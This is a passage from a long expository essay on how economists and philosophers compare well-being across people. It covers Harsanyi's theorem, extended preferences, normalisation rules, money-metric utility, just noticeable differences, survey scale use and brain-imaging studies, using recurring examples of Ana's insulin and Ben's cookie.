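W = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ + b.

These assumptions are weak for such a definite formula, but the theorem doesn't determine the weights. If we multiply Ben's utility by ten and divide his weight by ten, W stays the same. Harsanyi proposed choosing units that make all the weights equal, but the theorem doesn't support one choice of units over another.

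The theorem also assumes that people agree about probabilities. Suppose Ana and Ben each value a whole cookie at 1, half a cookie at 0.7 and no cookie at 0. They can split a cookie or bet it on whether it will rain. Ana is 90 percent sure of rain and Ben is 90 percent sure of a dry day, so each expects 0.9 from the bet and prefers it to half a cookie. If society respects shared preferences, it should prefer the bet too. But one of them will lose, so the bet always yields a total of 1, while sharing yields 1.4. Mongin proved in 1995 that if two people have different utilities and different subjective probabilities, society generally can't respect all their shared preferences and also have consistent beliefs and utilities of its own.

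Amartya Sen and the economist John Weymark raised a deeper objection, that the numbers may not measure well-being. Suppose Ana is indifferent between $400 for certain and a coin toss between $1,000 and nothing. Her von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities for $0, $400 and $1,000 can then be 0, ½ and 1. If we square the expected utility of every gamble, the same three sums get 0, ¼ and 1, and all her gambles stay in the same order. But the step from $400 to $1,000, which was as large as the step from nothing to $400, is now three times as large. The original numbers are more convenient, because the utility of a gamble is the average utility of its prizes, but this doesn't show that they measure how much good the money does her. Harsanyi's sum of utilities may therefore not be a sum of well-being.

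Mongin and Pivato think some critics go too far in concluding that these numbers do not measure well-being, when the objection shows only that they might not. Extra assumptions could connect the numbers to well-being, and each set of assumptions needs to be judged on its merits. Even if we leave the question open, we still have a formula of the form f₁(U₁) + f₂(U₂) + …, in which each f can be a nonlinear function of that person's utility. This isn't utilitarianism, but it is useful because it implies that how we should trade off Ana's utility against Ben's doesn't depend on how other people are doing.

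Grant, Kajii and colleagues (2011), in *Equally-Distributed Equivalent Utility, Ex Post Egalitarianism and Utilitarianism*, instead change the assumptions about the observer, who now also minds how unequal the result turns out to be. Suppose Ana and Ben can either toss a coin for something worth 1 to the winner and nothing to the loser, or each accept a compromise worth ½. Harsanyi's observer is indifferent, since each person expects ½ either way. An observer who minds inequality might take the square root of each person's utility, average the results and square that average. The toss is then worth only ¼, because one person always ends up with nothing, while the compromise is still worth ½. So imagining oneself in everyone's place doesn't by itself lead to adding up utilities.

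### Whose extended preferences count

Harsanyi expected all observers to agree once they had enough information. If one person would rather live an adventurous life with a taste for adventure, and another would rather live a quiet life with a taste for quiet, something must have caused the difference. He thought that if we included those causes in the description of each life, everyone would rank the lives the same way.

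Broome objects that this argument confuses what causes a preference with what the preference is about. Greaves and Lederman use his example of Olga, who values intellectual achievement over money, and Neil, who values money more. We can add to the description of each life the upbringing that produced its tastes. Even then, Olga may prefer the academic's life because her own upbringing shapes how she judges the two descriptions. Neil may prefer the banker's life for the same reason.

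We would then have to combine different people's extended preferences into one scale. In a companion paper, *Aggregating extended preferences*, Greaves and Lederman show that this runs into a version of Arrow's impossibility theorem. They recommend giving up Arrow's condition that the ranking of two options should depend only on how people rank those two.

The principle of acceptance causes trouble as well. Olga may think so little of a banker's values that, if she had to have them, she would still rather live as an academic. She and Neil then disagree about which life would be better for Neil. Suppose a plan to swap their jobs would leave each of them worse off in their own view. Suppose also that everyone would rather be Olga after the swap than Neil before it, and would rather be Neil after the swap than Olga before it. If we respect people's preferences about their own lives, and also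 any preference that everyone shares, we get

Olga before > Olga after > Neil before > Neil after > Olga before,

which is a circle. The principle of acceptance would prevent it by making Olga rank Neil's possible lives as he does, but Greaves and Lederman see no reason why a rational and informed person must do so.

They conclude that anyone who defines well-being as satisfied preference has three options, all bad. The first is to drop the principle of acceptance, which means overriding what people want for themselves. The second is to require that rational people prefer one life to another whenever it is better, while letting them disagree about everything else. But then two lives are incomparable whenever two people rank them in opposite ways, so a single person who thinks education is a curse could stop us from calling any educated life better. The third is to insist that all fully rational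 people have the same extended preferences. This is circular, because a preference is then rational if it matches the facts about who is better off, and those facts depend on what rational people prefer.

Matthew Adler tried to avoid some of these problems by having the observer sympathise with each person instead of imagining being them. An observer born in 1980 can't imagine having been born in the first century BC without imagining being someone else, but can still judge how well a person's life went. Gandjour notes that Adler's observer may take account of someone's preferences without treating them as decisive. Greaves and Lederman think this gives up the original aim, because comparisons now rest on a judgement about who is better off, when they were supposed to rest on preferences. That seems right, though it matters only to people who wanted to avoid such judgements. Harsanyi himself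 often wrote as if utility were a feeling of satisfaction. On that reading, the observer is making a fallible estimate of something real and needs evidence.

Pivato (2010) argues in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being* that if we can compare our own past and future selves, despite their differences, we can probably compare some other people's minds too, at least roughly. People who decide whether to study, see a therapist or take an addictive drug are choosing between future selves with different tastes. They also remember earlier selves and can say whether they enjoyed the piano more as teenagers. The resulting scale would let us rank someone healthy and safe above someone in a concentration camp, but perhaps not rank two healthy neighbours.

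A rough scale is enough for some decisions. If our best guess is that insulin helps Ana 10,000 times as much as a cookie helps Ben, we could be wrong by a factor of 1,000 and still be right to choose the insulin.

### Giving every scale the same length

The *zero-one rule* makes everyone's scale equally long by setting each person's worst option at 0 and their best at 1. It requires a list of options and each person's preferences between gambles. Unlike asking who would rather be whom, it doesn't require anyone to imagine being someone else.

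Suppose the list contains only two options, insulin for Ana and a cookie for Ben, and each person cares only about their own share. For Ana, the insulin is the best option and scores 1, while the cookie is the worst and scores 0. Ben's scores are the reverse. Each option totals 1, so the two options tie under the rule.

Adding an option can break the tie, even if nobody would choose it. Suppose there is a third option in which Ana gets no insulin and Ben breaks a leg. If avoiding the broken leg matters 999 times as much to Ben as getting the cookie, his scores are 0 for the broken leg, 0.999 for having no cookie and 1 for having one. Or suppose that in the third option Ben gets no cookie and Ana is tortured as well as denied insulin. If going without insulin is halfway between that and having it, her scores are 0 for being tortured and denied insulin, ½ for only going without insulin and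 1 for having it.

| Extra options on the list | Total if Ana gets insulin | Total if Ben gets the cookie | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | Tie |
| Broken leg for Ben | 1 + 0.999 = 1.999 | 0 + 1 = 1 | Insulin |
| Torture for Ana | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 | Cookie |
| Both | 1 + 0.999 = 1.999 | 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 | Insulin |

The rule gives a sensible answer when both people's scales include very bad outcomes, because the cookie then takes up only a small part of Ben's scale. But merely adding the possibility of torturing Ana means that Ben gets his cookie under the rule. Arrow thought this sort of dependence on other options made the rule "extremely unsatisfactory".

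In *Quantifying Inefficiency*, Gonczarowski and Segev (2026) avoid the problem by measuring each person's scale only across the *Pareto frontier*, the options and gambles that we can't improve on for one person without making someone else worse off. The broken leg and the torture are not on the frontier, so they no longer affect the result. Their rule follows from six axioms, and they use it to study ways of allocating goods without money, such as the common method of letting people take turns choosing in random order. They prove that no method that relies only on people's rankings and gives them no reason to lie can lower the worst-case loss of this random-order method by more than 28 percent. But in our example, only the insulin, the cookie and gambles between them are left on the frontier, so we are back to a tie. The rule ignores the broken leg, which was how we knew that the cookie mattered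 little to Ben.

*Variance normalisation* uses every option, not just the best and worst. It rescales each person's utilities so that everyone's have the same variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord developed it in 2014 to compare rival moral theories, and Greaves and Lederman list it among the ways of comparing utility between people.

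This also gives a tie when the only options are the insulin and the cookie, or when we add the option of giving nothing to anyone. Now suppose that Ben can choose between three flavours of cookie that he likes equally. There are then five options, of which one is good for Ana and three are good for Ben. The standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of her zero-one scores is 0.40 and that of his is 0.49. Dividing by these makes the insulin worth 2.5 to her and a cookie worth about 2.0 to him, so Ana wins. If there had been three equally good brands of insulin and one flavour of cookie, Ben would have won. To stop the result from depending on how many versions of each good we list, we would have to decide how much each option counts, and we can't work that out from people's preferences.

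The philosopher Daniel Hausman defended the zero-one rule in 1995. According to the summary in *The impossibility of interpersonal utility comparisons*, he wanted each scale to cover everything the person has ever conceived of, rather than a list as short as these. Suppose that on such a scale Ana is at 0.1 without insulin and 0.7 with it, while the cookie moves Ben from 0.7 to 0.70001. Ana gains 60,000 times as much as Ben, so the tie disappears under Hausman's version of the rule.

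People usually defend the rule as a way of treating everyone fairly, but Hausman argued that it follows from taking preference satisfaction literally. If two people are each in the worst situation they can conceive of, none of their preferences are satisfied, so neither is worse off than the other. Anyone who thinks one is worse off must be considering something other than satisfied preferences, such as pain. The same reasoning applies when each person is in the best situation they can conceive of. He added that the argument works only if each person's scale is cardinal and has a top and a bottom, and few people's preferences are that orderly.

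The argument has some merit, but the rule has odd results even on the widest list. Suppose a novel leads Ana to imagine a life so blissful that the best life she had imagined before now sits halfway up her scale. Her other numbers halve, so insulin adds only 0.3, although her body needs it as much as before. One commenter on the summary added that the rule would value a bacterium's move from its worst state to its best as highly as a human's, at least if bacteria have preferences that matter morally.

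Hausman accepted that people with vivid imaginations would cause trouble, but blamed the idea that well-being consists of satisfied preferences. He thought that taking this idea seriously leads to the zero-one rule, and that the rule's results are a reason to reject the idea. In a reply to *The impossibility of interpersonal utility comparisons*, Ruth Weintraub denied that he had shown the rule to be the only way to compare preferences. She also argued that if a theory of well-being must allow ethically acceptable comparisons, other plausible theories would fail too.

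### A change that everyone values equally

Stretching people's utility scales to the same length makes the distance from worst to best outcome count equally for everyone. Caradonna and Raines instead define the unit of utility by a change, such as an extra unit of some good, that always adds the same amount to everyone's utility.

With two goods, the first of which supplies the unit, person s has the *quasilinear* utility

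uˢ(x₁, x₂) = vˢ(x₂) + x₁,

where x₁ and x₂ are the amounts of the goods and vˢ can differ from person to person. Let the first good be bread, and suppose the insulin is worth 200 loaves to Ana while the cookie is worth half a loaf to Ben. Ana then gains 400 times as much, measured in bread.

This works only if adding the same amount of bread to two situations never changes which one a person prefers. Real bread fails this test because a person with an empty cupboard might choose a loaf over a cookie, but choose the cookie once they have twenty loaves. A unit based on equal percentage increases in everything a person has may fit people's preferences better.

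They prove that, once utilities share a common unit, a planner who meets conditions close to Arrow's must add them up. The conditions are that the planner uses only differences measured in that unit, treats people alike, never opposes a change that helps someone and hurts nobody, and ranks any two options using only people's utilities in those two.

They show that three familiar rules for choosing between gambles are all sums of this kind, using different units. Suppose a club will pay every member the same prize of $0, $50 or $100. On zero-one scales, $50 is worth 0.8 to Ana, who dislikes risk, and 0.3 to Ben, who enjoys it. The club can pay $50 for certain or toss a coin to decide between $0 and $100.

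| Change that serves as the unit | Rule | Total for $50 | Total for the coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving probability from $0 to $100 | Relative utilitarianism | 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.10 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.00 |
| Moving probability from $0 to $50 | Harsanyi's sum, with other weights | 1 + 1 = 2.00 | 0.63 + 1.67 = 2.29 |
| Raising the chance of every prize above $0 by the same percentage | Nash product | ln 0.8 + ln 0.3 = −1.43 | ln 0.5 + ln 0.5 = −1.39 |

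*Relative utilitarianism* is the economists' name for adding up zero-one utilities. It favours the certain $50. The second unit makes a shift of probability from $0 to $50 count equally for both people, so we divide Ana's utilities by 0.8 and Ben's by 0.3, and the coin toss wins. The *Nash product*, which gets its name from the mathematician John Nash, multiplies people's gains over the worst outcome. Adding logarithms ranks options in the same way as multiplying, and here it also favours the toss. (Strictly, the theory gives every prize some small chance, which hardly affects these totals.)

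Caradonna and Raines prove that when a society's preferences are varied enough, the only possible units for gambles are shifts of probability, changes like the one behind the Nash product, and combinations of the two. This rules out many ways of adding up utilities, such as adding their squares or cubes. But Ana and Ben have the same preferences in every row of the table, so the club can't use those preferences to choose a unit.

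On this theory, two people's utilities sometimes have no common unit. If we can only shift probability between insulin for Ana and a cookie for Ben, every change that helps one hurts the other. Their utilities are then not comparable, whereas under the zero-one rule the case is a tie.

None of these units measures feelings. Caradonna and Raines make "no claim that comparable profiles reflect the literal felicities experienced by each individual". A shared unit lets a planner add up numbers consistently, but it can't disprove the claim of Robbins's Brahmin that he is ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable.

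### Money as the common scale

Economists who want to respect people's preferences often use *money-metric utility*. They fix a set of reference prices and ask how much a person would have to spend at those prices to be as well off, in their own view, as they are now. This gives everyone a number in dollars, but a dollar on this measure need not be worth the same to each person.

Caradonna and Raines give an example with three households that have incomes of 1, 1 and 2. The richer household spends 80 percent of its income on one good, while the others spend 50 and 20 percent on it. A government can raise the same revenue by taxing either that good or the only other good. The households' preferences allow a common unit, an equal percentage increase in everything they consume. In that unit, the total loss is 0.65 from taxing the richer household's favourite good and 0.88 from taxing the other,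 so the first tax is better. Under money-metric utility with one particular set of reference prices, the losses are 1.55 and 1.31, so the second tax is better. No common change raises all three households' money-metric utilities equally, so Caradonna and Raines call the sum incoherent. They also quote Paul Samuelson, who helped develop the measure and called adding it up across people a "perversion".

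The same idea can take account of illness. A person's *healthy-equivalent income* is the income that, with full health, they would find exactly as good as their actual income and health. Suppose Ana has an income of $20,000 and takes insulin. If she would find $14,000 with full health equally good, her healthy-equivalent income is $14,000. Without insulin, it might be only $1,000, so insulin raises it by $13,000, while a cookie might raise Ben's by $2. This measure passes the test easily, and it uses only each person's preferences about their own life.

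Adding up healthy-equivalent incomes can still mislead. Suppose Ana and Ben each have utility ln y when healthy, where y is income, and 0.357 less when they have diabetes controlled by insulin. The condition then lowers their utility by the same amount. Ana, on $20,000, would give up $6,000 a year to be rid of it, so her healthy-equivalent income is $14,000. If Ben had the same condition and an income of $80,000, he would give up $24,000. Anyone who adds up these amounts will count a cure for Ben as worth four times as much as a cure for Ana, because his income is four times hers.

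We could correct for this by taking the logarithm of each healthy-equivalent income before adding, so that equal percentage gains count equally. But that requires a view about how fast marginal utility falls, and we can't infer that rate from preferences between income and health.

The comparison also depends on choosing full health as the standard. Suppose Ana and Ben are both healthy, with incomes of $20,000 and $21,000, so Ben is better off on this measure. Ana would give up 30 percent of her income to avoid diabetes, and Ben would give up only 5 percent. If the standard is instead life with diabetes, Ana would need an income of about $28,600 to be as well off as she is now, and Ben would need about $22,100. Ana is better off on this second measure, although neither person's life has changed.

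People who use healthy-equivalent income usually defend full health as the natural standard because healthy people can then be compared by income alone. But then any two healthy people with the same income count as equally well off by definition, even if one gets far more out of life than the other.

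## Comparing people by what they feel and report

Two healthy people with the same income may get very different amounts of pleasure from their lives, and we can't see the difference in their money or their choices. Francis Edgeworth, the economist who thought some classes had more capacity for pleasure than others, proposed measuring the pleasure itself. Experimental psychologists of his time were measuring how much heavier a weight must become before a person notices, and they called the smallest such change a *just noticeable difference*. Edgeworth applied the idea to happiness in *Mathematical Psychics* (1881): "Just-perceivable increments of pleasure, of all pleasures for all persons, are equateable." If a cookie improves Ana's afternoon by three noticeable steps and Ben's by two, Ana gains more by this measure.

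According to *Edgeworth's exact and naturally weighted evolutionary utilitarianism* (2025), Edgeworth modelled people as "quasi-Fechnerian" functions that included their capacity for pleasure. The name comes from Gustav Fechner, who built on an older finding that the smallest change people notice in something, such as a weight, is roughly a fixed percentage of its current size. If income worked the same way, and Ana noticed an improvement only when hers rose by 2 percent, she would notice about 35 improvements between $20,000 and $40,000, and another 35 between $40,000 and $80,000. Every doubling would add the same amount, as in Bernoulli's theory. But people may not perceive income the way they perceive weights.

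### Ng's majority axiom

Edgeworth asserted that everyone's noticeable steps count equally, and the economist Yew-Kwang Ng later tried to derive this. In *An Argument for Utilitarianism*, Ng and the philosopher Peter Singer start from *weak majority preference*, the principle that X is better for society than Y if at least half of the people prefer X to Y and nobody prefers Y to X. They expected many non-utilitarians to accept this principle.

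If people noticed every change, this principle would be even weaker than Pareto's rule, under which a change is an improvement if someone gains and nobody loses. It becomes powerful because people don't object to small losses they don't notice.

For a short derivation, we measure Ana's and Ben's utility in noticeable steps. We assume that the social ranking depends only on these numbers, is consistent, and doesn't jump when the numbers change slightly.

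1. Raise Ana by one step and lower Ben by 0.99 of a step. Ana prefers the change and Ben doesn't notice it, so half of the people are in favour and nobody is against. Society is better off.
2. The same holds if Ben loses 0.999 of a step, or 0.9999. Since the ranking doesn't jump, society can't be worse off when he loses exactly one.
3. Now swap their roles. Taking one step from Ana and giving one to Ben can't make society worse off either.
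4. Moving a step from one to the other and back again returns us to the start, so neither move can have made society better off. A step for Ana counts exactly as much as a step for Ben.

With four people, two moves give the same result. The first raises Ana and Cal by one step each and lowers Ben and Dee by one step each. The second raises Ana and Dee and lowers Ben and Cal by the same amount. Neither move changes social welfare. Cal and Dee end up where they began, while Ana has gained two steps and Ben has lost two. Strictly, this settles the exchange rate only for whole steps, and the rate can still vary slightly for fractions of a step. In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Ng concludes that social welfare is the unweighted sum of individual utilities.

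The axiom is stronger than it looks. Suppose we raise Ana by one step and lower Ben by 0.9, and do this ten times. Ben doesn't notice any single change, but he ends up nine steps lower, which he does notice. Anyone who thinks a nine-step loss for Ben could outweigh a ten-step gain for Ana must reject either the axiom or the requirement that society's ranking be consistent.

Robbins's Brahmin would reject Ng's axiom. He would say that each of his steps contains ten times as much happiness as an untouchable's, so a loss too small for him to notice could still be larger than the untouchable's gain. The axiom assumes from the start that this can't happen. So Ng has shown that people who accept a mild-looking rule about majorities must treat noticeable steps as equal, but he hasn't shown that the steps contain equal amounts of happiness.

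### The tea taster

Suppose Ben is a tea taster who can tell apart forty levels of enjoyment between the worst cup and the best, while Ana can tell apart ten. If we compare benefits by counting these levels, replacing the worst cup with the best does four times as much good for Ben as for Ana.

*Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market* (Argenziano and Gilboa, 2016) derives a weighted sum of utilities from a weak condition on society's preferences. Each person's weight is the inverse of their just noticeable difference. If we score both people's worst cup at 0 and best at 1, Ben's just noticeable difference is 1/40 and Ana's is 1/10, so their weights are 40 and 10. Ng's sum looks unweighted only because he uses the noticeable step as the unit of utility.

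Ng can avoid part of the problem because he counts steps in happiness, not flavour. If Ben can distinguish two teas but enjoys them equally, the difference between them doesn't count. But if he notices finer differences in his enjoyment than Ana does in hers, Ng's method still counts his cup of tea for more than hers, and it isn't clear that it should. Ben may enjoy tea more than Ana does, or he may enjoy it equally and only divide the enjoyment into finer steps, as a ruler marked in millimetres has more divisions than one of the same length marked in centimetres.

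Attention causes a similar difficulty. If Ana is exhausted, she may distinguish fewer levels of toothache than usual, but we wouldn't conclude that curing the toothache does her less good. The number of steps also depends on what counts as noticing. Psychologists typically require a person to identify the larger of two quantities 75 percent of the time. A stricter standard would give everyone fewer steps, and some people might lose more than others.

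The method probably works well for comparing Ana's insulin with Ben's cookie. Ana would pass through many noticeable steps between dangerous illness and ordinary health, while a cookie can't raise Ben more than a few. But nobody has counted these steps across a whole life, so researchers ask people to rate their lives on a much coarser scale.

### What a rise from 6 to 7 means

Suppose a survey asks Ana and Ben how satisfied they are with their lives, from 0 to 10, and both answers rise from 6 to 7. To conclude that they gained equally, we have to assume that they use the scale in the same way. If their starting points differ, we also have to assume that the steps are equal, so that going from 6 to 7 is as large an improvement as going from 2 to 3. Let h be how satisfied a person is and r the number they report. Both assumptions hold if

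r = s + t × h,

with the same s and t for everyone. The number s shifts all of a person's answers up or down, and t stretches them apart. Comparing gains requires only that people share t. To judge which of two people is more satisfied, we need them to share s as well.

The economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang attacked both assumptions in 2019. Two imaginary towns illustrate their first point. In one, half the residents answer 5 and half answer 9, which averages 7. In the other, half answer 6 and half answer 7, which averages 6.5, so the first town seems happier. But if the steps get smaller towards the top, answers of 5, 6, 7 and 9 might stand for true satisfaction of 0, 4, 6 and 7. The first town then averages 3.5 and the second 5, even though nobody's answer has changed and higher answers still mean more satisfaction.

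Many surveys offer only a few answers, such as "very happy", "pretty happy" and "not too happy", and people who give the same answer may differ a lot in how happy they are. Bond and Lang proved that the standard statistical models can't show which of two groups is happier on average unless satisfaction varies by exactly the same amount within both. They re-examined nine well-known topics in happiness research and reversed the standard results in each by changing the sizes of the steps between answers in ways they considered plausible. Estimates of η from happiness surveys are open to the same doubt, since unequal steps would change how fast marginal utility appears to fall.

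Some economists hoped to avoid the problem with *ordered probit*, a statistical model that uses only the order of the answers. But the model assumes that satisfaction follows a bell curve, and Fabian et al. (2024) show that if people's answers also follow one, this amounts to assuming equal steps.

In 2022, Caspar Kaiser and Andrew Oswald defended numerical ratings of feelings by comparing them with what people did later. They used about 700,000 observations of people in Australia, Britain and Germany over four decades. The less satisfied people said they were with their homes, partners or jobs, the more likely they were to leave them later, and people who reported worse health were more likely to go to hospital. The relationships were close to straight lines, so each further point of dissatisfaction went with a similar rise in the chance of leaving. A single rating also predicted behaviour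 better than a set of economic and social facts about the person.

The link between people's answers and their departures suggests that the answers carry real information. But concluding from a straight-line link that the steps on the scale are equal requires assuming that the chance of leaving also rises in a straight line with true dissatisfaction. If people tolerate mild unhappiness and leave when they are miserable, a straight line would mean that the steps are unequal.

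Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, tested the size of the steps by experiment and found only mild departures from equal steps. They then recalculated more than 40,000 estimates from over 80 papers in leading economics journals, allowing for departures of that size. The direction of an effect hardly ever changed, but the relative sizes of different effects were unreliable.

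Suppose one programme raises people from 3 to 4 and another raises the same number of people from 7 to 8. If every step on the scale is equal, they do equal good. If each step is 10 percent smaller than the one below it, the first programme does 1/0.9⁴, or about 1.5 times, as much good as the second. Both programmes do good under either assumption, but the assumption changes the ratio of their benefits, which we need to decide who should get a dollar.

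Another approach is to ask each person how large their own steps are. In *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment* (2025), people imagined choosing between a life they were sure of and a medical treatment that might leave them better off, worse off or, in some cases, dead. Their choices give each person a von Neumann–Morgenstern scale for life satisfaction. Like any scale of that kind, it also reflects their attitude to risk, and we can't use it to compare Ana's steps with Ben's.

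### Rating the darkness of a circle

Bond and Lang also ran tests that consistently found that different groups turn satisfaction into answers in different ways. One reason is that some people use only a few round numbers. Barrington-Leigh (2024) found that education, and to a lesser extent income, predicts who does this. After correcting for it, he concluded that earlier research had consistently underestimated how much extra income raises life satisfaction.

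Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023) tried to measure such differences directly in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*. They asked 3,358 online workers to answer questions about their own well-being on a slider from 0 ("Lowest level possible") to 100 ("Highest level possible"). The workers used the same slider to answer 18 *calibration questions*, each of which should have had the same true answer for everyone. Some asked how dark a circle was, and others asked about the well-being of an imaginary person in a short description.

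Earlier researchers had used only the imaginary people. The economist Angus Deaton and others objected that readers differ in empathy and may fill in missing details from their own lives. Readers have little reason to do this when they judge a circle.

Suppose Ben rates three circles at 20, 50 and 80, and Ana rates them at 40, 50 and 60. Ben spreads his answers three times as widely, so we might treat a 10-point rise in Ana's life satisfaction as equivalent to a 30-point rise in his. After allowing for careless errors, the researchers found that each person's calibration answers were close to a shifted and stretched version of anyone else's. Two numbers per person, like the s and t above, therefore describe most of the difference. People who gave high numbers on the calibration questions also tended to give high numbers for their own well-being, and those who spread their answers widely on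 one set of questions tended to do so on the other.

The correction was large for some purposes and negligible for others:

- The variance of well-being between people fell by more than half after the researchers removed both careless errors and differences in scale use. Much of the inequality in the original answers was therefore inequality in how people answer.
- The links between life satisfaction and people's demographic characteristics hardly changed.
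- Several of the links between anxiety and those characteristics did change.

The contrast arises because demographic groups gave similar answers when the typical answer was near 70, as it was for life satisfaction, but different ones when it was near 55.

There is good evidence that the method detects real differences in how people use the scale. When people rated their own height from 0 to 100, the correction brought their ratings closer to the heights they gave in ordinary units. When the researchers questioned people again, typically seven weeks later, nearly 90 percent of the variation in how widely people spread their answers had persisted. Only about half of the variation in how high they answered had persisted, so a person's s may partly reflect a mood or a passing habit.

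The correction is also incomplete, because only about three-fifths of the variation in scale use was common to all kinds of question. How somebody rates a circle therefore can't show everything about how they rate their life. The Unjournal's *Evaluation package*, a set of commissioned reviews, includes high praise for the method and a request for more diverse and reliable samples. Online workers who answer surveys for pay may use sliders differently from other people.

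Even perfect calibration would not show whether the Brahmin's claim is true. Suppose Ben feels everything ten times as strongly as Ana. They could still agree about how dark a circle is, and both could rate their lives at 70 if each takes "highest level possible" to mean the best life they can imagine for themselves. Such scores would reproduce the zero-one rule. Calibration corrects for differences in how people turn feelings into numbers, but we still need the principle of similarity to compare the feelings themselves.

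### Comparing people by brain signals

Neuroscientists have tried to compare people without relying on their answers. In an early test, Philippe Tobler and colleagues showed 14 people a series of abstract shapes. A picture of a 20-pence coin always followed one of the shapes, and participants could take a coin home if they predicted it correctly. According to Marginal Revolution's *Can Marginal Utility be Measured?* (2007), poorer people tended to learn which shape it was within about 12 trials, while richer people took longer. Scientific American's *Money Talks* reports that poorer people also had a larger increase in activity in the midbrain and striatum, regions involved in learning from rewards.

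Fourteen people are too few to establish much, and someone who learns quickly about a coin doesn't necessarily benefit more from it. A more ambitious project in Japan looked for a signal of utility itself. Matsumori, Iijima and colleagues presented its first results in a 2021 conference poster, *Interpersonal comparison of utility based on neuroimaging*. According to the final grant report, KAKEN's *2022 Fiscal Year Annual Research Report*, activity in two regions near the front of the brain, the anterior cingulate cortex and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, rose with utility in the economist's sense. Each yen received changed this signal more in people with lower household incomes.

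The researchers then asked impartial observers to compare participants with household incomes at or below the median with those above it. The observers judged that a yen was worth about twice as much to the poorer group. In a statistical test, the brain signals agreed with the observers' judgements, and the team then shared out real money according to the measured utilities.

To compare people using these signals, we have to assume that an equal change in the signal means an equal change in utility in every brain. The observers can't confirm this, because they had no access to anyone's feelings either. They probably relied on the common belief that money matters more to people who have less. The agreement shows that the brain measure fits this belief about two large groups, but the measure and the belief could both be wrong in the same direction. The signals can also differ between people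 for reasons such as age and health, because scanners detect changes in blood flow.

*Increasingly vague interpersonal welfare comparisons* explains when the assumption is safest. If two brains work identically, we can match each state of one to the same state of the other, and comparing two people is no harder than comparing two moments in one person's life. If the only difference is that one brain lacks some of the neurons that make pain unpleasant, we can still say which pain is probably worse. The comparison becomes vaguer as the differences increase.

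*Maximizing well-being and agency on the basis of interpersonal comparison*, a later progress report from Japan's science funding agency (JST), covers brain scans of several thousand people. Poorer people's brains responded more strongly to receiving money, but the activity that the researchers associate with wanting it was weaker. A hedonist would conclude that poorer people gain more from a yen, while a desire theorist might conclude the opposite. Brain scans cannot settle which response to count as utility.

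The reward regions also respond to other people's money. In a study Caltech announced in 2010, they responded more strongly when a poor person received money than when a rich person did, even when the rich person was the one being scanned. So a strong signal in Ben's brain may mean that he approves of Ana's good fortune, not that he has gained anything.

Brain scans can show how someone compares other people's preferences without showing whether the comparison is right. In *Neural reward representations enable utilitarian welfare maximization* (Soutschek and colleagues, 2024), participants learned what others liked by watching their choices, then chose for the whole group. Activity in the participants' ventromedial prefrontal cortex represented the strength of different people's preferences on one scale. That scale reflected each participant's own estimates of the preferences, which could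 have been wrong.

### Large groups and named individuals

All these methods do better with averages. Suppose everyone's steps are equal but people stretch their answers differently, so that person i reports a gain of tᵢ × gᵢ when the true gain is gᵢ. If how much people stretch their answers is unrelated to how much they gain, then in a large group

average reported gain ≈ average t × average true gain.

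When two groups have the same average t, t cancels, so the ratio of their reported gains equals the ratio of their true gains. Differences in how strongly people feel cancel in the same way, as long as they are unrelated to income.

Differences in t don't cancel out when we compare two individuals. If t averages 1 and has a standard deviation of 0.4, the two people could easily have values of 0.6 and 1.4. If both truly gained the same amount, one would report a gain more than twice as large as the other's.

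A larger sample doesn't help if groups use the scale differently. If the same change in feeling moves poorer people's answers 20 percent less on average, surveys will understate their gains by 20 percent. Benjamin and colleagues found demographic differences in scale use, though these were small compared with the differences between people in the same group. Calibration questions can correct group averages for this. They help much less with a single person, because a handful of answers gives a biased and noisy estimate of how that person uses the scale, so the researchers designed their corrections for averages and other group statistics.

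If surveys show that a thousand dollars raises life satisfaction twice as much among poor people as among rich people, that is fairly good evidence that poor people gain more on average, but weak evidence that they gain exactly twice as much. But if Ana reports a gain of 2 points and Ben a gain of 1, we can't tell which of them gained more. A much larger gap would be stronger evidence. If everyone's t is between ½ and 2, scale use can change the ratio between two people's gains by at most a factor of four. Ana would then have gained more if she reported a gain of 5 and Ben a gain of 1, unless the steps on the scale are very unequal or Ben feels things far more strongly than she does.

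## How a need such as insulin changes the value of money

Two people who feel everything equally strongly can still gain different amounts from a dollar, because one may need something that the other doesn't. Bernoulli gives the example of a rich prisoner who has 2,000 ducats and needs another 2,000 to pay his ransom. By Bernoulli's own formula, a gift of 2,000 ducats adds ln 2, or about 0.69, to the prisoner's utility because it doubles his wealth. The same gift adds more, ln 3 or about 1.10, to the utility of a free man with 1,000 ducats because it triples his. The formula goes wrong here because it depends only on how much a man has, and the prisoner's gain comes from using the next 2,000 ducats to buy his freedom.

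That gain also depends on the size of the ransom, which is 4,000 ducats in Bernoulli's story. If the ransom were 2,000, the prisoner could already pay it, and the gift would do about as much for him as for any other man of his wealth. If it were 10,000, the gift would not be enough to free him.

Illness constantly produces cases similar to the ones Bernoulli thought too rare to matter. More than seven million Americans use insulin, according to *Health Outcome Changes in Individuals With Type 1 Diabetes* (Giannouchos, Ukert and Buchmueller, 2024). Around two million Americans have type 1 diabetes and need insulin for life.

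### The insulin and the money that buys it

A vial of insulin can keep Ana alive. Ben is healthy, so it would help him only if he sold it, and injecting it could kill him. We can therefore give the insulin to Ana without knowing how either of them benefits from money. But it doesn't follow that Ana would gain more than Ben from an extra dollar.

Suppose Ana has $20,000 a year and her insulin costs $500. She will buy the insulin before almost anything else, which leaves her with $19,500. An extra dollar then buys her a little more food or a slightly better flat, as it would for a healthy person with $19,500. The insulin is worth far more to her than $500, but it affects the value of an extra dollar almost entirely through its price, which reduces how much she can spend on everything else.

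This changes if Ana can't afford the insulin. If she has $400 and needs $500 by Friday, the next $100 may keep her out of hospital, and she is in much the same position as the prisoner. So a need can make money extremely valuable until the person meets it, and then have only a small effect on the value of money.

### Four ways to put a need into the curve

Suppose that Ana and Ben would each have utility ln c if they were healthy, where c is the money a person has. We want to divide $40,000 between them to maximize their total utility. The best division depends on how Ana's illness affects her utility, and there are four main possibilities.

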